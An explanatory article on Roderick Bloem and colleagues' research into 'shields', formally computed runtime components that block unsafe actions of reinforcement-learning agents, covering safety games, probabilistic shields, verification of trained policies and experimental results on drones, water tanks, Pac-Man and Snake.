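# Roderick Bloem on what formal verification can guarantee for learning systems

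## Why Bloem would check a learner's actions instead of proving its policy safe

Roderick Bloem is a computer scientist at Graz University of Technology in Austria. He works on formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets its requirements, and on reactive synthesis, which automatically builds a correct system from those requirements. According to his university profile (TU Graz, *Roderick Bloem*), he received his doctorate from the University of Colorado at Boulder in 2001, has been a full professor at Graz since 2008, and is an editor of the *Handbook of Model Checking*, a reference work on algorithms for checking models of systems.

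Bloem and his co-authors hold that engineers can give a learning system a hard safety guarantee without proving anything about what it has learned. A separate component called a shield checks each action before it takes effect and stops the unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed shields for learning systems. The two fullest statements of the argument are a survey, *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022), and a magazine article, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025). Bloem rarely makes this argument alone, and the first author of both pieces is Bettina Könighofer, who took her PhD under him and now has her own group at Graz.

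### A drone, a policy and a shield

The 2025 article uses a delivery drone as its running example. In reinforcement learning, an agent (here the program flying the drone) picks an action, and its environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. Over many attempts, the agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that earns a high total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores the policy. While learning, the agent has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

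Suppose the town is a grid of cells and the wind blows from the southwest. A drone just southwest of a building chooses to fly north. With probability *p* it arrives in the cell to the north, and with probability 1 − *p* the wind carries it diagonally into the building. This model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and a probability for each possible result of an action. An MDP is one kind of environment model, a mathematical description of how the surroundings can respond to the agent's actions.

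A specification defines precisely, usually in logic, which behaviour is allowed. For the drone, it might be that it never hits a building. This is a safety property, which means that something bad must never happen, so any violation shows up after finitely many steps. "The drone eventually delivers the parcel" is not a safety property, because a drone that hasn't delivered the parcel after an hour could still do so later. A shield is a component that engineers compute from a specification and a model of the environment. It blocks or replaces actions that would risk violating the specification.

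### The argument of the 2022 survey

Reinforcement learning alone does not guarantee safety, during training or afterwards. An agent that learns only by trial and error has to try many unsafe actions to find out that they are unsafe. Designers can subtract reward for each crash, but Könighofer and colleagues point out in the 2025 article that even an agent that has stopped exploring and takes the best action it has found may still choose an unsafe one.

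The survey first reviews other remedies from machine learning researchers. Some estimate how uncertain a network's output is, for instance by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. These estimates remain unreliable, since a perfect one would take an infinite amount of data. Other researchers build detectors for inputs unlike the training data, but some unusual inputs produce outputs with low variance and so look ordinary. Good detection also often takes extra data or expert knowledge that may not exist. Training for robustness helps a network cope with disturbances and rare cases, but no automatic check can establish whether a system generalises well enough never to produce an unsafe output. Like testing, all these methods can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain. Könighofer and colleagues accept that the methods make systems safer, but object that they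 give no strict guarantee, or even a soft probabilistic one.

According to the survey, a learning system's behaviour is not known in advance and is often random, so its safety "cannot be verified upfront even if it were safe". A proof needs a fixed policy, and a policy in training keeps changing. In *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems*, a lecture based on joint work with Bloem, Ehlers (2019) raised the same difficulty, asking how to assure the quality of something "not known at design time". Ehlers also objected to the usual standard, under which the learned behaviour only has to be good enough once exploration ends. That standard leaves somebody else to make the exploration safe, and it rules out systems that keep adapting in use.

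Researchers in formal methods usually treat the learner as a black box whose actions might be adversarial. They assume nothing about which action the learner will propose, so their proof has to hold for the worst possible choice at every step. The guarantee therefore covers a well-trained policy, a badly trained one and an untrained one that picks actions at random.

Engineers already use monitors that watch a running program and step in when its record of events is about to break a rule. Könighofer and colleagues argue that this can be too late for a learner in a physical environment. The drone in its cell beside the building has hit nothing, so its record is clean. But if it can only move north or east, the wind may push it into the wall either way, and a monitor that steps in at this point has no safe action to substitute. The mistake was the earlier move that brought the drone there.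 This seldom matters for ordinary software, according to the survey, because the surroundings only behave in certain ways and the program may well cope with those, but a learner that explores has no record of coping with its surroundings.

An enforcer therefore has to look ahead, sometimes over an unknown length of time, and account for what the environment could do as well as what the agent has done. This is why a shield needs an environment model when a simple monitor does not. A shield also has to respond immediately, because the wind keeps acting on a drone in flight while the shield computes.

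Bloem makes the case more informally in *Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the abstract of a 2023 talk at the University of Trento. He grants that your reinforcement learning system works great, then asks, "does it give you any guarantees? I thought not." Shields, he says, can ensure that a system works correctly "even if the system has bugs", and if the bugs are few, the shielded system will behave much like the original. By calling a learner's failures bugs, Bloem treats a trained network like any other piece of engineering that nobody has managed to verify. The abstract omits the main condition, given in the 2025 article, that the guarantee is always relative to the model of the world.

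### When the policy has stopped changing

The survey's sentence about verifying upfront doesn't distinguish between systems that are still learning and systems that have stopped. The claim is hard to dispute while a system is learning, because there is no final policy to examine and a proof about the current network may not hold after further training. But many systems are trained first and then frozen. A frozen network is a fixed mathematical function, and the agent's choices involve no randomness if it always takes its top-ranked action. In principle, it is possible to prove things about such a function, however complicated it is. The survey understates what verifiers do by mentioning the verification of a network's robustness only in passing, among measures that fall short of a strict guarantee.

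For frozen policies, the case for shields has to rest on the difficulty of verification. Könighofer (2023) gave this reason in *Trusted Reinforcement Learning*, a set of slides that draws on her earlier work with Bloem. She wrote that verification may be inconclusive, or the system too complicated to verify, when somebody still needs certainty. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a news item from Graz, Baustädter (2026) quotes her on the resulting advantage of shields, which is that "the entire system does not have to be verified". The size of this advantage depends on what verifiers can do, and they have been improving.

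*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the most mature methods, which check one decision at a time. The engineer supplies the network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of forbidden outputs, and the verifier searches for an input *x* in *X* such that *f*(*x*) lies in *Y*. For a robot facing an obstacle, *X* might contain every sensor reading within a certain noise level of the true one, and *Y* the decision to drive forward. If a complete verifier finds no such *x*, this proves that the robot will not drive forward on any of those readings, even though there are infinitely many. However, the problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

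The policies in their comparison are small, fully connected networks for tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft and avoiding collisions between aircraft. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list sizes for comparable problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The aircraft collision networks have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. Networks that come with learned certificates of safe control have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and a benchmark on the stability of a small flying vehicle has 275. The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but there the verifier checks whether changing some pixels can change the label, not where a vehicle will be ten seconds later.

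The drone's specification requires an answer to that last question. A verifier must follow the policy and the environment together, step by step, and show that no path from any permitted starting state reaches an unsafe one. Marzari and colleagues find that such multi-step checks scale badly. The verifier usually overestimates the set of reachable states, and the excess grows with the number of steps until the result is too imprecise to prove anything. Verifying policies with internal memory remains an open problem, as does verifying policies built on transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

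Verification has made progress on small tasks, though. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) work with controllers that divide the state space into finitely many boxes and assign one action to each. Their tool computes every state the controlled system might reach. If that set stops growing without including an unsafe state, the controller is safe at all future times. If the check fails, the tool searches backwards for an earlier decision to change and patches only the boxes concerned. It repaired unsafe controllers on three benchmarks, including one for docking and one for a car. Trained policies can therefore now be verified over time, at least for small tasks and controllers designed with verification in mind. However, for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, exact reachability is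 undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

A multi-step proof needs a model of the environment just as a shield does, so verifying the policy directly does not save an engineer from building one. Bloem's approach also has an advantage for large networks. The computation needed to build a shield depends on the environment model and the specification, so a policy with a billion parameters is no harder to shield than one with five hundred. However, Marzari and colleagues observe that shields with such guarantees have so far worked mainly in small, discrete settings. Because the difficulty depends on the size of the environment rather than the network, shielding looks like a good choice for a large network steering a drone through a simple grid, but much less so for a small network in a crowded street.

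### Using a verifier to rest the shield

The two methods can also work together. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks. In the simpler task, Particle World, an agent with four distance sensors must cross a flat arena without hitting anything. The networks have only two hidden layers of 16 units each. The five best agents reached their target in 91 to 97 percent of attempts and did not collide in 100 random trials. But a verifier found inputs on which each of them would drive into an obstacle. None of the hundreds of policies the team analysed was safe on all inputs.

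This is a problem for anyone who hopes to verify a policy and then leave it alone. The verifier found that the policy was unsafe, but it could not supply a safe action to replace the bad one, as a shield does. With a shield, the five agents had no collisions, compared with collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62 percent without one. But the shield ran at every step and made the agents 31 to 40 times slower, although it changed only about 5 to 11 percent of their actions. The slowdown is less serious than those multiples suggest, because the baseline network is so small that it takes almost no time to run, and the team had given the shield 1,000 logical formulas.

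Corsi and colleagues therefore use a verifier to find out where the shield is unnecessary. A fast sampling method first splits the space of inputs into regions that look safe and regions that do not. A slower, exact verifier then tries to prove that the safe-looking regions are safe and reclassifies any in which it finds a counterexample. Because tens of thousands of small unsafe regions can remain, the next step merges them into fewer, larger ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which adds running time but does no harm. When the agent runs, the shield switches on only if the current input is in a region that has not been proved safe.

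In Particle World, the shield was then active for 29 to 45 percent of the steps, and the slowdown fell to a factor of 13 to 22. The exact verification took about 1.5 to 2.25 hours per policy on a computing cluster, for networks with fewer than 500 parameters. On the second task, a robot steering by laser sensors, the savings ranged from 20 to 71 percent. The team skipped the exact verification there to save time, so the regions where the shield is inactive are safe only with high probability. An obstacle can also go undetected between two laser beams, and no proof about the network's response to its inputs can rule that out.

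The map of safe regions also applies to only one fixed network. If an engineer retrains the policy even slightly, the hours of verification have to be repeated, whereas a shield computed without reference to the network stays valid as long as the task and its surroundings stay the same. The map is of little use during training because the weights change constantly, so the shield would have to stay on throughout. Corsi and colleagues leave the training phase to future work.

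## How a shield is computed and what it proves

Bloem first worked on shields for hardware. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) considers circuits that are too complex to verify or whose supplier does not share the source code. Its example is a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may have car sensors, pedestrian buttons and elaborate timing, but only three rules are critical: the two roads never have green together, both turn red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both are red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The shield reads the controller's inputs and outputs and corrects a wrong output in the same time step. Otherwise it has to leave the outputs unchanged, because the controller also does useful things that are not in the specification.

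Leaving the controller alone is difficult after a faulty output. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller now outputs green for both roads. The shield could legally turn both lights red or keep the farm road green. But to check the next output, it also needs the controller's position in its cycle, which cannot be determined from a faulty output. The shield therefore follows every legal possibility in parallel until later outputs rule some of them out. Bloem and colleagues call this approach "innocent until proved guilty".

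They also limit how long the shield may interfere. Once a violation is unavoidable, a *k*-stabilizing shield may change the outputs for at most *k* consecutive steps, and then it must pass them through unchanged. If the controller makes another mistake during those steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer minimizes its changes. The tool that computes the shield tries *k* = 1 first and raises *k* if no such shield exists. For the traffic light, *k* = 1 was enough. The team planted two rare bugs in a controller, and each time the shield turned both lights red for one step and then passed the controller's outputs through unchanged.

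Some specifications have no such *k*. If a circuit must pick one of two output patterns and keep to it forever, an ambiguous first output can commit the shield to the wrong pattern, and the shield then has to overrule the circuit permanently. Following several possibilities in parallel also makes the worst-case computing time grow exponentially with the size of the specification. The team tried nine combinations of rules for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared connection. For three of them, the computation ran for over an hour without a result.

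The 2015 design assumes that violations are rare, which is reasonable for a circuit that mostly works but not for a learner that starts by choosing actions at random. Alshiekh and colleagues dropped the *k*-step limit and the parallel bookkeeping. Their shield checks each action separately, and because it records the action that actually reaches the environment, it doesn't have to infer what the learner intended. They also added a model of the environment. The 2015 shield allowed for any input at any time, which suits an emergency sensor but not a car, because no action would be safe if a wall could appear anywhere at any moment.

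### From a specification to a set of safe actions

The engineer writes the specification in a temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. Software translates the specification into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states. At each step, the automaton reads one observation and one action, and it enters an error state if they violate the specification. Its current state records the relevant history, such as how long a valve has been open. The environment model is also an automaton. It must allow everything the real environment can do and may allow more, but it needs no probabilities.

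Pairing the states of the two automata gives a safety game, in which the agent tries to avoid unsafe states whatever the environment does. The algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states. Let *D*₀ be the set of unsafe states. Each round then computes a larger set:

*D*ᵢ₊₁ = *D*ᵢ ∪ { *s* : for every action *a*, some response of the environment leads from *s* into *D*ᵢ }

In the delivery drone's town, the first round adds the cell beside the building, where moving either north or east could end in the wall. The next two rounds add cells from which the wind can force a crash within two or three moves. The algorithm stops when a round adds nothing, which must happen eventually because there are finitely many states. The remaining states form the winning region *W*. In each state of *W*, the shield allows an action only if every possible environment response leads to a state in *W*.

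The safety proof is an induction over time steps. The system must start in *W*, since no shield can guarantee safety from a state outside it. If the system is in *W* at step *t*, at least one action must keep it there, since otherwise the algorithm would have removed the state. The shield allows only such actions, so the system is still in *W* at step *t* + 1. As *W* contains no unsafe state, the system never reaches one. The guarantee is absolute because it covers every environment behaviour that the model allows, however improbable. It also holds for any policy, because the proof does not depend on how the agent chooses among the allowed actions.

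Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield is maximally permissive for its model, meaning that it blocks no more than it must. For every blocked action, they construct an environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far, and in which the action carries some chance of a violation whatever the learner does afterwards. The action may be harmless in the real environment, but the model and the observations so far are not enough to establish that.

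### The water tank

The worked example in the same paper is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and when it is closed, none does. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must never run dry or overflow. The learner has to save energy without being given the relationship between energy use and water level, and the shield can be computed without any information about the heating.

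The water level changes by 0 litres (1 in, 1 out) to +2 litres (2 in, 0 out) per second while the valve is open, and by −1 to 0 litres per second while it is closed. The second in which the valve switches counts as the first of the three. The formula only requires a level above 0 and below 100 litres, but Alshiekh and colleagues use an automaton that accepts levels from 1 to 99, so the shield keeps a one-litre margin at each end.

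Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 3 × 2 = 6 litres. The level *L* must therefore satisfy *L* + 6 ≤ 99, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing the valve can drain 3 × 1 = 3 litres, so *L* − 3 ≥ 1, and the shield blocks closing it below 4 litres. If the three seconds began only after the switch, the valve would hold each setting for four seconds and the limits would be 91 and 5 litres.

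The backward search finds these limits automatically. The model divides the tank's level into 100 one-litre bands. The specification's automaton has six states: open and free to close, closed and free to open, and two for each of the waiting periods. Combining the bands with the automaton's states gives 600 game states, and the game has two more, one for violations and one for runs in which the tank's behaviour has departed from the model.

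Suppose the level is between 1 and 2 litres and the valve has been closed for two seconds. The valve has to stay closed for a third second, and the outflow may take the level below 1 litre, so the algorithm marks this state. In the next round it marks the state with 2 to 3 litres and the valve closed for one second. With 3 to 4 litres and the valve open, closing it could lead to that marked state, but leaving it open is safe. The algorithm therefore keeps this state in the winning region, and the shield blocks only the action "close".

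Near the lowest and highest safe levels, the shield allows the learner only one action. If the valve is closed and the level drops below 2 litres, the learner must choose "open", because keeping the valve closed for another second could take the level below 1 litre. If the valve is open and the level is above 97 litres, it must choose "close".

### Before or after the learner chooses

A pre-shield gives the agent the list of safe actions to choose from, so the learning algorithm must be able to accept such a list. According to Könighofer and colleagues in the 2025 article, several common algorithms have versions that do, including proximal policy optimization (PPO) and deep Q-learning. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. It works with any learning algorithm, and even with a finished policy that was trained without the shield.

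A post-shield can confuse the learner about which action earned a reward, for example when the agent proposes "close" and the shield executes "open" instead. The 2025 article's advice is to credit the executed action. Alshiekh and colleagues do this too, and discuss two ways to treat the rejected proposal. The learner can penalize it, and so learn that it is unsafe without executing it, or give it the same reward as the replacement. With the second method, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Even with a penalty, the final policy isn't guaranteed to be free of unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training with either method.

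The choice of replacement action also matters. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. The agent can then learn about several actions in a single step. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present a Python library that offers both kinds of shield. For a post-shield, the user decides whether the replacement is the least risky action, the safe action the agent values most, or a fixed action such as braking. They warn that corrections may still bias what the agent learns.

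A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. This argument applies only if the shield always picks its replacement by the same rule, or with the same probabilities, when the situation and the proposals are the same. A shield that loosens as the agent improves, which the 2025 article suggests for shields that permit some risk, does not meet this condition while it is changing. In general, the learner must also observe the shield's internal state. For example, whether the shield lets the learner close the valve at 50 litres depends on how recently the valve opened, which the learner cannot tell from the water level alone. For simple rules such as "never hit a wall", the shield may need no memory, and observing the environment is then enough.

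The algorithm converges only to the best policy that the shield allows, which can get less reward than the best policy overall if the model is very conservative. The result also applies only to algorithms that already had a convergence guarantee without the shield, and deep reinforcement learning usually has none.

### Training with a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on several small tasks.

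| Task | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot visiting regions of a 9 × 9 grid with walls and bombs | 2 seconds | Only the unshielded learners had negative rewards; the shielded one tended to learn faster |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | Only a shielded learner that ranked three actions, without penalties, found the best route |
| Simulated car circling a block, steered by a neural network | 2 seconds | The unshielded car was still crashing at the end; the shielded car never crashed and learned faster |
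| Water tank | Under 1 second | Both learners found an optimal policy, the shielded one much sooner |
| Pac-Man in an 18 × 5 maze with one ghost | Under 7 seconds | The shielded learner cleared the maze from the first episode |

A longer version of the paper adds the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. There the shield prevented all violations but did not change the learner's score. The learner saw only the screen, while the shield read the oxygen level, the depth and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator.

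The 2025 article extends the delivery drone example with a second drone on the grid. The shield's model assumes that the second drone is trying to collide with the first, so the guarantee holds however the second drone flies. Könighofer and colleagues trained agents with and without a pre-shield for about 120,000 time steps, using a version of PPO that accepts a list of allowed actions, and averaged the results over five runs. Agents earned a reward for delivering the parcel, lost reward for a collision and lost a little for every step. The shielded agent never collided and learned the task much faster. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but only after accumulating many violations (the chart's scale runs to 1,500).

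The shielded agents had no violations, as the proof guarantees if the simulator behaves as the model allows. Under that condition, a violation would have meant a bug in the software. The experiments are therefore informative mainly about learning speed, where the shielded agent has a head start. Its shield already contains a solution to the hardest part of the task, avoiding the other drone, which the unshielded agent has to learn by crashing. The comparison is fair for an engineer who has a model anyway, but it is weaker evidence on whether a model is worth building when none exists.

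The unshielded agent does not always catch up. Pranger and Könighofer ran a similar test, again averaged over five runs, in which an agent crosses a grid while an adversary patrols it. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, and its reward stayed low. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, even though its shield assumed a worst-case adversary and the real one followed a fixed route. The shield's pessimism did little harm there, but according to the 2025 article, a restrictive shield can also slow learning, because visiting unsafe states sometimes helps an agent understand its task.

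### Why arriving is harder to enforce than not crashing

A drone that never takes off satisfies the requirement "never hit a building". An engineer might rule this out by also requiring the drone to eventually reach its destination. Requirements like this, which no finite stretch of behaviour can show to be violated, are called liveness properties.

The backward search has no starting point here, because no state is a violation in itself. A shield can still block moves that make arrival impossible, such as draining the battery too far from the destination. But an agent that keeps to the remaining moves can still circle forever without arriving. Könighofer and colleagues note that blocking is enough if the agent keeps trying every allowed action at random, as some learners do. Without such an assumption, the shield must at some point force the drone towards its destination, but it is unclear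 when, since the drone might have gone there by itself a little later. One approach they mention assigns penalties to violations and to interventions, and weighs the two.

Alternatively, the engineer can set a deadline. "Arrive within 30 minutes" is a safety property, because a drone that is still flying after 31 minutes has violated it. Bloem and colleagues used deadlines this way in 2015, but the automaton then has to count the steps, which can add a lot of computing time. For one common type of requirement, that one event must happen between two others, raising the deadline from 12 steps to 16 increased the computing time from 5.4 seconds to 377. A simpler requirement, that an event must happen within 256 steps, took only 33 seconds.

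### How large a model can be

The backward search takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions in the game graph. This is about as fast as such a computation could be, but the graph can be enormous because every new feature multiplies the number of states. One drone on a 20 × 20 grid has 400 possible positions. Two drones have 160,000 combinations of positions, three have 64 million, and four have more than 25 billion, without including wind or battery charge.

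The main remedy is to leave out of the model whatever does not affect safety. The drone's destination and the temperature matter to the learner but not to a shield that only prevents collisions. The shield's model can therefore be far smaller than the agent's learning environment, and it can be small enough to analyse even when finding the best policy by the same methods would be infeasible.

In the 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues write that the best current approaches can handle environments with billions of states, and that real applications may need far more. For the number of states, they cite *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), in which Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues analyse only the safety-relevant part of the MDP to compute shields that permit some risk. The billions of states are therefore probably those of the whole environment, not of the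 graph that the algorithm has to search.

Pranger and Könighofer's library builds on Tempest, which they believe is the only tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments. Tempest stores every state of the model individually, which they acknowledge limits it to small state spaces. They plan to add symbolic methods, which represent large sets of states with compact formulas. The 2015 tool already used such methods for part of its work.

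## What a shield can promise when some risk is unavoidable

An absolute shield exists only if the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. Many real machines can't guarantee this because their sensors and actuators occasionally fail, and the result can be catastrophic. Könighofer and colleagues note in the 2025 article that a model without failures is too optimistic, while a worst-case model in which sensors always fail is too pessimistic to give a useful shield. The delivery drone may also be unable to rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically enough.

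Even where an absolute shield exists, it may block most of the agent's actions, because a safety game treats rare events the same as common ones. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Jansen, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues argued that forbidding every possible violation limits exploration, and that there may be no policy that meets such a strict requirement. They proposed shields that tolerate a small probability of violation.

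### Comparing each action with the safest one

The shield that Jansen and colleagues published in 2020 works on an MDP, so it can use the probability of each result. For every action *a*, a model checker computes *v*(*a*), the probability of a violation if the agent takes *a* and then acts as safely as possible. Let *v*\* be the value for the safest action available. The shield allows *a* if

δ · *v*(*a*) ≤ *v*\*

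where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. If δ = 0.5 and the safest action carries a risk of 2 percent, the agent may take any action with a risk of up to 4 percent.

This rule always leaves the agent at least one action, but it sets no fixed limit on the risk. Where the safest action has a 40 percent chance of ending badly, the same shield allows actions with an 80 percent chance. The rule is also oddly strict when some action carries no risk, because then *v*\* = 0 and the shield blocks every action with any risk, however small, unless δ is 0.

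Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a series of bad choices could still violate the specification with high probability, because *v*(*a*) assumes safe behaviour afterwards. They considered assuming the worst behaviour instead and setting a fixed limit, but such a shield might block too much or leave the agent with no action at all.

### A limit on the risk within *h* steps

The 2025 article replaces the comparison with a fixed limit ε and a horizon of *h* steps. An action counts as safe if, after taking it, the agent can still keep the chance of a violation during the next *h* steps at or below ε. The winning region is the set of states with at least one safe action.

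Let *x*ₕ(*s*) be the minimal probability of reaching an unsafe state within *h* steps from state *s*. It equals 1 if *s* is unsafe, and *x*₀(*s*) = 0 for every other state. Otherwise,

*x*ₕ(*s*) = minₐ Σₛ′ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *x*ₕ₋₁(*s*′)

where *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′. The sum is the risk of a single action, and the shield compares it with ε. The running time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

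Suppose a long wall runs along the east side of the drone's route. The drone can move only north or east, and with probability 0.05 the wind pushes it diagonally to the northeast. In a cell beside the wall, moving east always causes a crash and moving north causes one with probability 0.05, so *x*₁ = 0.05. One column further west, the two-step risk is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 for moving north and 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.05 for moving east. If ε = 0.01 and the action counts as the first of the two steps, the shield allows north and blocks east. The safety game would exclude both columns from its winning region, because repeated gusts could force a crash from either.

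Wind can still blow a drone that obeys this shield into the cell beside the wall, where no action meets the limit of 0.01. Unlike an absolute shield, a probabilistic one can let the agent leave the winning region, so it needs a fallback. The article suggests either a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available.

The horizon is finite because small risks add up. If every step carries an unavoidable risk of 0.1 percent, the chance of a violation is 63 percent after 1,000 steps and over 99 percent after 5,000. Over unlimited time it is 100 percent, so an infinite horizon would make the rule almost as conservative as an absolute shield. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the battery life or the time a safety procedure takes. Jansen and colleagues had two further reasons for a finite horizon: model errors accumulate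 over longer horizons, and a short horizon leaves far fewer states to analyse.

### How a 10 percent limit can allow a 34 percent risk

The 2025 article includes a small example in which this rule fails. An agent passes through four states in a row and chooses action A or action B in each. A is harmless. B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the next state. The specification requires that the total probability of reaching a bad state within four steps not exceed 0.1, so a policy may take B at most once.

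At the first state the shield allows B, because the agent could choose A from then on and the total risk would be exactly 0.1. If the agent survives, the shield repeats the calculation at the second state. The calculation leaves out the risk already taken, so the shield allows B again. An agent that takes B every time reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.3439, more than three times the limit.

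Könighofer and colleagues call this a "clear downside" but accept it because the alternatives also have drawbacks. The shield could allow B only if the agent has not taken it before. Researchers have studied such permissive policies, but they tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they restrict an agent because of risks it has already survived. The shield could also forbid B altogether. That works here, but in general this rule can block every action even when safe policies exist.

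Whether past risks should count depends on what the limit is for. A drone that has survived a gust is in no more danger because of it, which is a reason to count only future risk. But an operator who has promised that at most 5 percent of flights will crash has to count the risk over the whole flight. With ε = 0.05, a policy that takes a 5 percent risk at each of 20 steps crashes with probability 0.64. This shield establishes only that each action it approves leaves the agent a way to continue within the limit. It does not give a probabilistic guarantee for every policy in the usual sense, which is a proof that the chance of reaching an unsafe state stays below a stated limit.

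### Pac-Man, forklifts and wind

Jansen and colleagues tested their 2020 shield on Pac-Man, with a horizon of 10 steps. The agent earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze. It lost 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost caught it. The results cover 300 training games for each maze.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Average score without and with shield | Games won without and with shield |
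|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | −360 and 535 | 4% and 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | −196 and 254 | 4% and 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1 hour | −221 and −41 | 1% and 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | −129 and 340 | 0% and 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze. In the largest maze, however, the ghosts still caught the shielded agent in almost every game, since a game ended only when the agent cleared the maze or was caught. Jansen and colleagues explain that three or four ghosts can encircle Pac-Man, and a shield that looks 10 steps ahead cannot keep it out of the trap for long enough. Their shield also became less strict when the agent stopped making progress, which may have lost it some games. The shield helped the agent survive longer and collect more dots, but did not keep the risk low over a whole game.

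In the second experiment, a forklift shared a warehouse with other forklifts. The crowded area near the exit was the most dangerous, so the team shielded only the crossings closest to it. The agent completed 16 percent of its runs without a shield, 31 percent with two shielded crossings, 59 percent with four and 71 percent with eight. Shielding more crossings than that made little difference. An engineer can therefore avoid much of the computation by finding the few places where the danger is concentrated.

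In the 2025 article, the delivery drone flies among buildings, and in each cell the wind has a 5 percent chance of displacing it. Könighofer and colleagues trained one agent without a shield and others with a horizon of 20 steps and ε set to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower limits ε led to fewer crashes. The unshielded agent learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap where it risked hitting a building. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, the agents still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. With ε = 0, the agent had to fly around the buildings and earned a lower reward.

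The agents that were allowed some risk learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent and the one with ε = 0. This is good evidence that allowing a small risk can be worthwhile, though it comes from a single map. The article reports the cumulative number of crashes during training, not the share of flights that crashed, so the experiment does not show whether the risk per flight stayed below 3 or 5 percent.

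### Computing the shield during operation

The Pac-Man shield took hours to compute because the team analysed every decision the agent might face. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), again including Bloem, proposed analysing only the decisions that come up, while the agent is running. For example, a service robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the next crossing, so the shield can use that time to analyse the next decision. It builds a small MDP of everything that could happen up to the crossing and for *h* steps afterwards, including all the ways other robots might move. Then it computes the risk of each turn. If another robot commits to a direction before the first reaches the crossing, the shield can update its result.

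An extended study, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), tests the method on a two-player version of the game Snake. The snakes' long bodies create a huge number of configurations. In 200 measurements, every computation with a horizon of up to 17 steps took less than a second. With 20 steps, the average was below a second and the worst case about 3 seconds. Computation time grows exponentially with the horizon, and near 30 steps the worst cases took minutes. With a horizon of 15, a simple learner never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on, compared with 54 for a learner trained without one.

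Könighofer and colleagues give no upper bound on the computing time, so the agent may arrive at a crossing before the shield has finished. They therefore recommend the method only where the agent can safely wait. A warehouse robot can stop, but a drone in wind may be unable to do so safely. The method is also unsuitable if the agent must decide at every step, because the shield then has almost no time between decisions and the MDPs, which are otherwise small, become large.

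In the same study, deep-learning agents trained with a shield did worse after it was removed than an agent trained without one. The agent trained without a shield won 870 of 1,000 games, while one trained with a shield won 698. A penalty of 100 points for each blocked action raised that only to 741 or 776, depending on how strict the shield was. The team suggests that the agent has trouble linking the penalty to a collision because the penalized move comes long before the collision it might cause. All four agents won between 906 and 925 games when they played with a shield.

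### No shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

Online shielding reduces the computing time but keeps the forward-looking rule. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), Heck, Macák and colleagues ask whether a better rule exists. One of them, Sebastian Junges, also co-wrote the 2020 paper and the 2025 article. They call a shield safe if it keeps the total probability of ever reaching an unsafe state at or below a limit ν, whatever policy it is attached to. A shield is maximally permissive if it never interferes with a policy that already meets the limit. Absolute shields, with ν = 0, have both properties. They prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1 there is an MDP in which no shield has both.

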